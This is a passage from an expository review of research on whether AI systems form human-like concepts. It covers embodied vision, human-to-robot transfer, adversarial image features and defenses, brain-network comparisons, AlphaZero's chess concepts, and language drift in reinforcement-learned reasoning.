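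Pandey and colleagues then replaced the alterations with a simulated retina. Human eyes see colour best in a small central area, and most cells in the rest of the retina don't distinguish colours. With a simple retina that showed colour only in a small central area, all but the smallest network learned to group objects by shape. When the colour area was larger, the networks continued to group by colour. The networks, videos and training task were the same in each case, so the difference came from the simulated retina.

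Changing one sense organ changed which objects a network treated as alike, which is strong evidence that a body can influence concepts. The result also supports Kulveit's view that the same surroundings can lead to different concepts in different learners. However, a network with a more realistic retina grouped objects by shape even with a larger colour area, so a small colour area isn't necessary.

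In these experiments, a program decided how the camera moved. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead let agents choose their own movements in the virtual chamber and rewarded them for finding new or unpredictable views. Only 5% of the agents learned to recognise the object from new angles, compared with 87% of the chicks. Another 21% preferred the unfamiliar object, which often looked more like the view they had trained on.

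Choosing their own movements was therefore not enough to make the agents learn like chicks. But these agents had very simple visual systems, and the test measured which object they approached, so it doesn't establish how they represented the objects. An agent that has learned to seek novelty may approach the unfamiliar object even if it can tell the two apart.

### Watching an action and carrying it out

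Some neurons in macaques fire both when the animal performs an action and when it sees another individual perform it. Zhu and colleagues looked for a similar connection between two separately trained AI models, one that recognised actions in videos and one that controlled a simulated robot arm.

The two models had different representation spaces, so the researchers trained one linear map for each to bring both into a shared space. For matching vectors $z_i^u$ from a video and $z_i^e$ from the robot controller, the training penalty was

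$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i^u, z_i^e)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z_i^u, z_j^e)/\tau)},$$

averaged with the same penalty in the other direction. It is small when a video is closer to its matching action than to the other actions, and $\tau$ controls how strictly the penalty treats near misses. On new examples, the closest vector was the correct match more than 60% of the time. Matches were more accurate for actions that the models had recognised or performed successfully.

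The videos showed robot arms, so this result doesn't show that human and robot actions have similar representations. The video model and the robot controller might represent "open the top drawer" similarly because they had learned from similar words. The researchers matched actions by their instructions, the controller received those instructions as input, and the video model had learned to match videos with text.

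Zhu and colleagues then trained the models together and rewarded them for agreeing. Accuracy at recognising actions rose from 71.6% to 74.9%, and the robot's success rate rose from 85.3% to 88.8%. Matching examples with the same instruction generally worked better than matching all examples of the same broad action, such as opening any drawer, because the tasks required the robot to choose a particular drawer.

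In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded about 14 hours of people's actions with cameras worn on the head and wrists. They used the video to train a robot-control model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model had already learned from many robot demonstrations, and the new videos introduced homes, objects or rules that were missing from the robot data.

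| Task | Training on robot data only | Training on robot data and human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

Models benefited much more from the human videos when their earlier training was more varied. Those with no robot training, or with only a quarter of the variety of scenes and tasks, could not benefit. The researchers think varied training leads a model to represent actions in a way that doesn't depend on who or what performs them.

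The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that performance improved. The researchers displayed the model's representations with t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Human and robot data formed separate groups in models with little earlier training, and overlapped more as the training became more varied. But t-SNE can distort distances, and the researchers didn't measure the similarity numerically. Other changes in what the models learned may also have contributed to the improvement.

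The training also gave the model considerable help in matching people with robots, so it didn't have to discover on its own that a hand and a gripper can do the same job. The researchers represented each hand by the position and angle of the palm and two fingers, in much the same form as a robot's gripper. They also added written descriptions of each step to both the human and the robot data.

### Whether a human-shaped body adds anything

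The robots in these tests had arms with simple grippers, so a human-shaped body isn't necessary for learning useful skills from people. In one test, Kareer and colleagues compared the human videos with demonstrations from a different robot arm. Both made the robot better at clearing a table, but demonstrations from the same type of robot helped more. The model seemed to learn from a person much as it did from another kind of robot.

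That comparison covers skills, and a human-shaped body might still affect concepts. A home contains stairs, door handles and chairs that people designed to fit human bodies, so a robot with legs and hands could use them in more of the ways people do. Let $L(b, d)$ be the human-likeness of a system with body $b$ after training in environment $d$. What the body adds to the effect of a home is

$$\big[L(b_{\text{human}}, d_{\text{home}}) - L(b_{\text{other}}, d_{\text{home}})\big] - \big[L(b_{\text{human}}, d_{\text{other}}) - L(b_{\text{other}}, d_{\text{other}})\big].$$

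Suppose a human-shaped robot scores 0.05 higher than a wheeled one after training in a home, and also 0.05 higher after training in a cave. Its body makes its concepts more human-like, but the home doesn't increase that advantage. If the two robots instead score the same after training in the cave, the whole advantage depends on having a human-shaped body in a place built for people.

There is some reason to expect the second result for objects such as chairs. A robot that can sit down and lean back would benefit from distinguishing chairs from stools, while a wheeled robot might treat both as obstacles. But the wheeled robot would also need the distinction if people asked it to fetch a chair. An experiment on the effect of bodies would therefore have to give both robots the same spoken and written instructions, or none.

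## Where systems trained on human data still differ from people

Labels record the answers people give, but not how people arrive at them. Someone sorting photographs of cats and dogs probably looks at ears, snouts and fur. A network trained on the same photographs can use any pattern that correlates with the labels, including patterns too faint for people to see. A network and a person can therefore agree on nearly every ordinary photograph and still have different concepts.

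### How an adversarial image works

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although people still see the original object. To make one, an attacker might start with a photograph of a dog and pick a wrong label $t$, such as "cat". The attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's score $s_t$ for "cat", then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score:

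$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x}\right).$$

The attacker repeats this step many times, keeping every colour value close to the original. A common limit on the change is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values.

An invented example shows why such small changes can work. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel's brightness varies independently from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 50 steps. On average, each pixel is one step brighter than a midpoint in dog pictures and one step darker in cat pictures. Nobody could see this difference, but averaging over all the pixels reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 steps, so a network that relies on the average classifies about 98% of pictures correctly. If an attacker darkens every pixel by two steps, the network labels about 98% of the dog pictures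 as cats.

### Invisible patterns that predict human labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real classifiers rely on patterns of this kind. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number. With two categories, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst small alteration $\delta$:

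$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

In the invented example, $y\,f(x)$ averages 1 before the attack and −1 after it, so the average brightness is useful but not robust.

To test whether such features exist in real photographs, the researchers built training sets that look mislabelled to people. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog slightly until a trained classifier called it a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole collection, trained a new network from scratch on the result, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful.

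| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, the same wrong label for every picture in a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog is labeled "cat" in training, a network that relied on the dogs' visible shape would fail the test. The networks must have learned from the alterations, which contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

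Both the data and the training objective cause this, because the photographs contain these patterns and the usual loss rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label. The architecture seems less important, because the new networks didn't need the same design as the original. In a related test, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network (one trained on altered pictures with correct labels) to make versions of the photographs that kept mainly the features it used. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on these versions was much harder to fool.

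If networks share features that people can't see, that would also explain why an image that fools one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled pictures, and those that learned more from the pictures were also fooled more often by images made to fool the original network. Two networks can therefore share features that people don't use.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial images that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a single network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the invisible patterns were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. This objection casts doubt on how generally useful the patterns are, but not on the finding that they predict labels.

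People may also be able to detect some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did better than chance on most of the images. It also raises the question of whether the patterns are real aspects of the world or artefacts. The mislabelled training sets can't show which, because a pattern that comes from cats' fur and one that comes from how people photograph cats would both predict the label.

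### Training on several resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, attribute networks' vulnerability to adversarial images to a difference in how people and networks learn. People see an object from many distances and angles while their eyes keep moving, whereas a classifier receives a fixed grid of pixels with a label. To reduce this difference, they gave a network four versions of each picture at once, measuring 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side. They added random noise to each version, shifted it by up to three pixels and slightly changed its contrast and colour.

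They also used the network's earlier layers. When an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the earlier layers still mostly represent a dog. They therefore took predictions from several layers and combined them with a rule called CrossMax. It adjusted the scores so that no single layer or label could dominate, then took a middling score for each label instead of the highest, so an attacker would have to fool several layers at once.

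The remaining errors looked meaningful to people. When the researchers altered a picture to raise the classifier's score for a category, the changes resembled that category rather than noise. The classifier also seemed hard to fool. Under a standard set of attacks with the 8/255 limit, it correctly classified about 72% of pictures in CIFAR-10 and 48% in CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial images usually make sense to people will also be robust.

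Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the standard attacks had been too weak. The defense's random noise and CrossMax hid the direction in which an attacker should change the pixels, a problem called gradient masking. The researchers therefore designed their attack on a version that averaged the layers' predictions instead of using CrossMax, and calculated each step from many random versions of the picture. They then used the resulting images against the full classifier.

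| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Stronger attack | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from networks that Zhang and colleagues trained with the published code, and the attacks covered 100 test pictures. Fort found a bug in an earlier version of their evaluation, which had allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The figures above are from the corrected version.

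The images are still readable, but the correction shows that their readability doesn't imply robustness. Some successful attacks made changes that looked meaningful, such as giving a cat dog-like features, but others did not. Training on several resolutions therefore seems to make some of a network's features more human-like while leaving others that are not. The correction also weakens one piece of support for Kulveit's convergent abstraction hypothesis, the claim that such classifiers are more robust.

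### Better classifiers as worse models of the brain

For several years, networks that classified images more accurately also predicted brain activity better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this trend has reversed. Two of their three comparisons were with the inferotemporal (IT) cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing important for recognising objects.

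The first comparison used Brain-Score, a public benchmark that fits a linear map from a network's activity to the activity of recorded neurons. More accurate networks were better at predicting neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above that accuracy, the match declined.

The second comparison tested hundreds of networks from a public library against recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural images. Of these networks, 111 classified ImageNet pictures about as accurately as people, and four did better. One of the four, EVA-02 (2023), matched IT cortex only as well as MobileNetV3 (2019).

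Participants in an online game highlighted the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object. Linsley and colleagues compared maps of these highlights with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. An adversarially trained network matched best, capturing about half of the variation in the human maps. The match fell sharply among more accurate networks, which relied more on features such as backgrounds and watermarks.

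The most likely explanation is that the training objective rewards accuracy however a network achieves it. Once a network has learned the features people use, it can improve only by finding other features or combining the same ones better. For example, a watermark might help identify a category because certain websites publish many pictures of it. In that case, the feature comes from a human-built environment but makes the network less human-like. Mehta and Bonner found that training on 1,000 categories weakens the match with human similarity judgments. This also suggests that the objective is responsible, since all the networks in the public library were last trained on ImageNet categories.

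But these are comparisons between existing networks, which differ in many ways at once. Linsley and colleagues looked for design choices, such as architecture, size and training data, that could explain why some of the more accurate networks matched the brain better than others, and found none. In the controlled comparison by Raugel and colleagues, larger versions of DINOv3 matched human brain activity slightly better than smaller ones, so the decline isn't universal. It could matter that those networks learned without labels, or that the researchers recorded people instead of monkeys.

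### Predicting a network from neurons

Most comparisons between artificial networks and brains measure how well a network's units predict the activity of neurons. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) also measured how well neurons predict the network's units. The two results can differ greatly. Suppose a brain region responds only to an object's shape, while a network has one unit for shape and another for an unrelated texture. The network predicts the brain region perfectly, but the brain region predicts only one of the network's two units.

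York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the best networks explained about 50% of the variation in macaque IT neurons, but many of the networks' units could not be predicted from those neurons. Predictions from one monkey to another, by contrast, worked about equally well in both directions. The test images included 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, in natural or artificial scenes, and 300 outlines, drawings or other variations of the same objects.

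The predictable units also seem to matter more for human-like behaviour. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), Muzellec and Kar found that the units neurons predicted best were also better at predicting how accurately people and macaques told objects apart. The difference between the units is therefore less likely to be only noise.

Part of the asymmetry may still come from how it is measured. Researchers can record only a small sample of the neurons in IT cortex, but they can read every unit in a network. A feature that seems absent from the brain may be present in neurons that nobody recorded. The comparison between monkeys doesn't fully rule this out, because two small samples may both capture mainly the features most common in IT cortex.

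Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, argue for testing predictions both from network to brain and from brain to network, though they acknowledge that sampling could affect the latter. They compare a network with a brain using the same kind of mapping that works between two brains. For human fMRI data, predictions from network to brain hardly distinguished the candidate networks, while predictions from brain to network separated them clearly. Adding a training objective that made neighbouring units respond alike, as neighbouring neurons often do, produced the best match to the brain.

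Flexible mappings from network units to brain responses can also hide differences between the two. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) limited how many network units could contribute to predicting each V1 neuron. A random network predicted the neurons nearly as well as a trained one only when it could use hundreds of units. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* finds that network units that respond to one category, such as faces, lack the stable response profiles of the corresponding brain regions, although a weighted combination of the network's features can still predict those regions' responses.

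Odd-one-out judgments have the same problem when researchers fit a network to them. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human choices, then used one network at a time to simulate human answers. When they refitted all 20 to the simulated answers, the network that had produced them fit best in fewer than 80% of cases, even with millions of answers. Guessing would be right in 5% of cases, so the method is informative, but the best-fitting network may not be the one most like people.

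### Sentences that differ in who did what to whom

The sentences "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the equipment to the cameraman" contain the same words but describe different events. A model that averages its word vectors gives them identical representations. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025, revised May 2026) used sentences like these in *When word order matters* to test whether language models represent sentence structure as the brain does.

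Thirty people read 108 sentences in an fMRI scanner. To make each of the six sets of sentences, the researchers started with a basic sentence and added, removed, replaced or swapped parts. Another 502 people rated how similar pairs of sentences were in meaning. The researchers used RSA to compare the scans and ratings with several models. One model grouped word vectors by their role in the event, such as the person acting or the thing moved. Another represented each sentence as a graph of relations. The table gives correlations for the 918 pairs in which both sentences came from the same set. These sentences shared many words.

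| Model | Match with the brain's language areas | Match with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of relations | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word vectors grouped by role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

A negative correlation means that pairs the model represented as more similar tended to produce less similar brain activity. The transformers did better than the simple average but represented sentences with swapped roles as too similar. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers included pairs from different sets, because words alone are usually enough to tell those sentences apart.

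This result is weaker evidence about concepts than it first appears, because people's own similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data. A poor match with the brain therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model differs from human judgment. Fodor and colleagues suggest that a difference in tasks may explain the low correlation, since people in the scanner read one sentence at a time, while raters compared two. The highest correlation with the brain data was also only 0.070.

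Reviewers of *When word order matters* raised further concerns about the measure. The choice of similarity formula could change a model's correlation from positive to negative. The match with the structured models was also clearest in the visual cortex. It weakened elsewhere after the researchers controlled for visual activity, although the ranking of the models stayed the same. One reviewer noted that a transformer matched the brain best across all sentences.

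Transformers clearly have the missing information. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the same pairs directly, its ratings correlated at 0.838 with human ratings, higher than those of any model in the table. GPT-4 also identified the roles for the role-based model. The study therefore shows that a transformer's summary vector for a sentence gives too little weight to roles, not that transformers fail to understand who did what. This could result from how the model was trained to summarise, or from reducing a sentence to a single vector.

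Ordinary stories may not reveal whether a language model gives too little weight to roles, meaning who does what to whom. HealthDay's *Study Finds Human Language Processing Mirrors How AI Understands Words* (2026) reports an experiment in which people listened to a spoken story, and later brain responses matched deeper layers of language models. Sentences in a story usually differ in their words as well as their structure, so a model with this weakness can still match brain responses fairly well.

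### The same picture from differently organised networks

Two networks can produce exactly the same output and still be organised very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) showed this with small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every position produces the whole picture, and each unit's activity across all positions can also be displayed as a picture.

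One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 pictures at a time. Visitors chose the ones they liked, and the program made altered copies of the networks that drew them. Over many generations, this produced a network that draws a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of reducing error through small corrections. The new network learned to draw an effectively identical skull.

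A simple case shows how their insides could differ. To draw a symmetrical pattern, a network can calculate the distance from the middle, $|x|$, and apply one rule $g(|x|)$ to both sides. It can also learn a separate rule for each side:

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} g_1(x) & x < 0 \\ g_2(x) & x \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

If $g_1(x) = g(-x)$ and $g_2(x) = g(x)$, the pictures are identical. But changing $g$ affects both sides equally, while changing $g_1$ affects only the left.

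The Picbreeder network resembled the first case. Symmetry appeared in its early layers, and changing a single weight could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the SGD network, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, and entangled because one part affects things that should be independent. They propose that conventional training tends to produce it.

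This difference must come from how each network reached its solution, because the SGD network was trained on the correct colour for every pixel and had the same architecture as the Picbreeder network. The Picbreeder network grew from simpler ones and had no fixed target. People also chose the parents of each generation, which may have favoured networks that could vary in ways people find interesting. Human choices during training might therefore have organised the network in a way that training on the finished human-made picture could not.

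It's unclear how far this applies to large models. A network that draws one skull has no other pictures to learn from, so it gains little from representing symmetry in general. Kumar and colleagues treat the skull as an analogy and do not claim that all training by SGD has this result. They give a possible example from GPT-3, which added three pencils, two pens and four erasers correctly in all three attempts but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests its arithmetic depended on the objects. However, one pair of questions is weak evidence about the model's internal organisation, and GPT-3 dates from 2020.

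### Whether better training closes the gaps

Better training might remove many of these differences, but the evidence is mixed on whether more data and larger networks of the same kind would be enough. Errors like GPT-3's have become harder to find in newer models. But Kumar and colleagues point out that correct answers can't show whether a model's internal organisation has improved, as the two skulls illustrate. In vision, Linsley and colleagues found that networks matched people and monkeys less well as their accuracy rose.

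There is better evidence for changing what training rewards. Adversarial training minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ after the worst small alteration to each picture:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. This discourages a network from using patterns that a small change can reverse, and may explain why an adversarially trained network best matched the human maps of important features.

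Linsley and colleagues also describe a more direct method, harmonization, which adds a penalty during ordinary ImageNet training when a network relies on different pixels from those people highlighted. Harmonized networks matched IT neurons significantly better and responded to adversarial attacks in a more human-like way. Training on human similarity judgments similarly brings a network's groupings closer to human ones. These results show that current architectures can learn more human-like features. But both methods supply extra information about people, which suggests that photographs and category labels don't fully specify human concepts.

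A change to the objective can help even without such information. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks on 100 unlabelled images from each ImageNet category, with the same architecture throughout. In some networks, they added a penalty that controlled how quickly variation falls off from the largest direction of the representation to the smaller ones. If direction $i$ has a share $\lambda_i$ of the variation, then

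$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

and the penalty pushed $\alpha$ towards a chosen value. A higher $\alpha$ concentrates the variation in fewer directions. In the networks with the highest values, macaque IT neurons explained 29% of the variation in the network's units, up from 12%.

As predictions of the network from neurons improved, predictions of neurons from the network got worse. The harmonic mean of the two rose from about 20% to 31%. The researchers call the loss in predicting neurons modest, but these averages imply that it fell from more than half of the variation to roughly a third. The reverse predictions may also have improved simply because the network had fewer independent features to predict, since a network can become more predictable by losing features people lack, without gaining any that it was missing.

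There are also signs that standard training can produce well-organised representations. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) tested transformers on artificial sequences made from several separate processes. Five processes with three states each have $3^5 = 243$ joint states. Tracking the probabilities of all the joint states takes 242 numbers, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The paper concludes that transformers tend to learn the more compact representation. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) instead proposes adding a loss, inspired by the patterns inside Picbreeder networks, that encourages regular representations.

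The results on artificial sequences are evidence that conventional training does not always entangle independent things. They are weaker evidence about fracture, because the model needs to represent each process only once. A test for fracture would need data in which the same rule applies in several places, such as the two sides of a face, or adding pencils and adding chickens. It would then check whether changing the rule in one place also changes it in the others.

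## What systems learn from self-play and their own output

Some AI systems learn from data that AI produced, but people contribute something different to each kind. A chess program that plays only against itself needs no records of human games. A language model that practises mathematics after pretraining has already learned from an enormous amount of human text, and a model that learns from other models' writing gets human ideas indirectly.

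| Training | What AI produces | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from scratch | Every game | The rules and the scoring |
| Reinforcement learning after pretraining | Attempts at solutions | The pretraining text, usually the problems, and the test for a right answer |
| Training on text that models wrote | The new text | The original text behind the first model, and any later selection |

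### Human chess concepts in a self-taught program

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess without any human games. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. The network's weights are random at the start, so the program's first moves are random too. A search procedure uses the network to look ahead, and the network then learns to match the moves the search chose and the actual result of the game.

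McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined whether the network had developed concepts that human players use, such as material (the total value of a player's pieces), mobility and the safety of the king. They took numerical versions of these from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose evaluation rules people wrote, and programmed 116 more themselves. For each concept $c$ and each layer of the network, they looked for weights $w$ that would recover the concept's value from the layer's activity $z$:

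$$\min_w\; \operatorname{mean}\big[(w^\top z - c)^2\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1.$$

The last term favours solutions that use few units. The researchers repeated the test at many points in training and compared the results with those from an untrained network and from the raw board.

Many human concepts became easy to recover from AlphaZero during training, often after about 32,000 of its million training steps. To test whether these concepts also mattered to AlphaZero's judgment, researchers tried to predict its estimate of a game's result from the concepts alone. The concepts developed in a sensible order.

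| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space began to predict AlphaZero's estimates |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility began to matter, then grew in importance |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | AlphaZero adopted standard opening moves |
| 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces approached those that human players use |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reviewed games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results and noticed a similar order. The version after 16,000 training steps misjudged material, the one after 32,000 had largely learned to judge it, and later versions differed mainly in how well they judged attacks on the king.

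AlphaZero's concepts only partly resembled human ones. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's score for threats became easier to recover from its network, then harder. For most concepts, accuracy peaked by the middle of the network, and the researchers couldn't explain most of the patterns they found in its later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. McGrath and colleagues used positions from human games, so their results don't show how well the concepts fit positions that only AlphaZero would reach.

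AlphaZero also developed differently from human players. Its choice of first move narrowed during training, from 4.32 bits of entropy to 2.86, while the choices in recorded human games widened over the centuries, from 0.33 bits to 1.87. The reason is unclear. One possibility is that the historical records cover mostly expert players, while AlphaZero's data include its games as a beginner.

Separate training runs also produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two runs of AlphaZero gave one reply a probability of 86% to 89%, and two others gave the other reply 89% to 93%. The basic concepts seem to follow from the game, while some specific preferences depend on the random start of training.

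### Chess ideas missing from human games

A search for human concepts can find only what people already know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for concepts without naming them first. They began with positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, since the better choice probably depended on something AlphaZero had learned late.

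For each position, AlphaZero's search supplies a preferred sequence of moves and some worse ones. If a concept explains the preference, the network's activity should contain more of it along the preferred sequence. Let $z_t^+$ be the activity after $t$ moves of the preferred sequence and $z_t^-$ the activity after $t$ moves of a worse one. The researchers looked for the vector $v$ that solves

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \text{ for every } t.$$

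They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

This produces many vectors, and some fit only a single position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. In the examples the researchers show, training on a concept's positions helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

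They then checked whether the remaining concepts were new. They tried to rebuild each vector from the $k$ main directions of activity in human games ($u_i^{H}$), and again from those in AlphaZero's own games ($u_i^{A}$). The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

$$N_k = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{H} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{A} \Big\rVert^2.$$

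A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. These two steps would leave about 175 of 10,000 initial vectors.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. They attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

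| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. This is encouraging but weak evidence that they learned the concepts, because no comparison group studied unrelated positions, and the players may simply have learned from the first round to expect surprising moves. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

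One puzzle shows what such a concept might involve. AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king's position, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. If Black continues in a certain way, White can then give up the queen, worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6. Players know about provoking weaknesses and about sacrifices, but they wouldn't normally combine them like this. The concepts therefore seem to be new combinations of familiar ideas, rather than ideas that people can't understand. But the researchers kept only concepts they could teach from a few examples, which made this result more likely.

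### What the rules of chess contribute

People invented chess, so AlphaZero learned in a human-built environment even though it never saw a human game. The rules give a queen more possible moves than a bishop and end the game when a king can't escape check, so any strong player needs to know what a queen is worth and whether the king is safe. Self-play removes human examples and labels but keeps the structure of the game, so AlphaZero is good evidence that structure alone can produce some human concepts. Wentworth's hypothesis would predict this, though chess is a much simpler environment than the physical world.

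These experiments don't measure the effect of a human-designed environment, because they didn't compare chess with a similar game that people hadn't designed. People may also have kept playing chess for centuries because it rewards ideas they find natural. Researchers could test this by generating games with random rules, having people and programs learn each one separately, and comparing their concepts. If people and programs agreed as much about these games as they do about chess, the human design of chess would matter little.

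### How rewarding only the answer frees the reasoning

Current language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them partly on problems with answers that a program can check. If $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities, $x$ is a problem, $z$ the written steps and $y^*$ the right answer, the expected reward is

$$R = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y^* \mid x, z).$$

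The steps affect the reward only by making the right answer more or less likely. "Three notebooks at $4 cost $12" and "nb 12 ok" get the same reward if the model is equally likely to answer correctly after either.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes an early example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The developers started with a pretrained model and rewarded it for correct answers and for marking where its reasoning began and ended. For each problem, the model wrote 16 responses. A response with reward $r_i$ received the score

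$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

If 4 of 16 responses are correct and earn 1 point each, each correct response gets a normalized score of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the whole text of a correct response more likely, including odd words that did not help make it correct.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The developers then trained another model, DeepSeek-R1, on several thousand examples of conversational reasoning and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The text became easier to read, but performance fell slightly.

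A model that mixes two languages may still be using human concepts, since it learned both languages in pretraining and bilingual people also switch between languages. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) finds that as reinforcement learning proceeds, models return to the language that was most common in pretraining, even when this greatly reduces performance in less common languages. In these cases the reward changes which human material the model uses and doesn't introduce anything non-human.

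### When the wording drifts

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study a more serious change, where models use words in new ways or write text that seems meaningless to people. They measure this drift as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from human language, and prove that rewarding answers alone puts no upper limit on it. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, does put an upper limit on drift.

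They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This sounds as if better models must become less readable, but the measure covers the answers as well as the steps. Suppose human solutions to a problem end in the right answer 60% of the time, and a model's written steps stay exactly as human as before. If the model answers correctly with probability $q$, the divergence is

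$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{q} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{1-q}.$$

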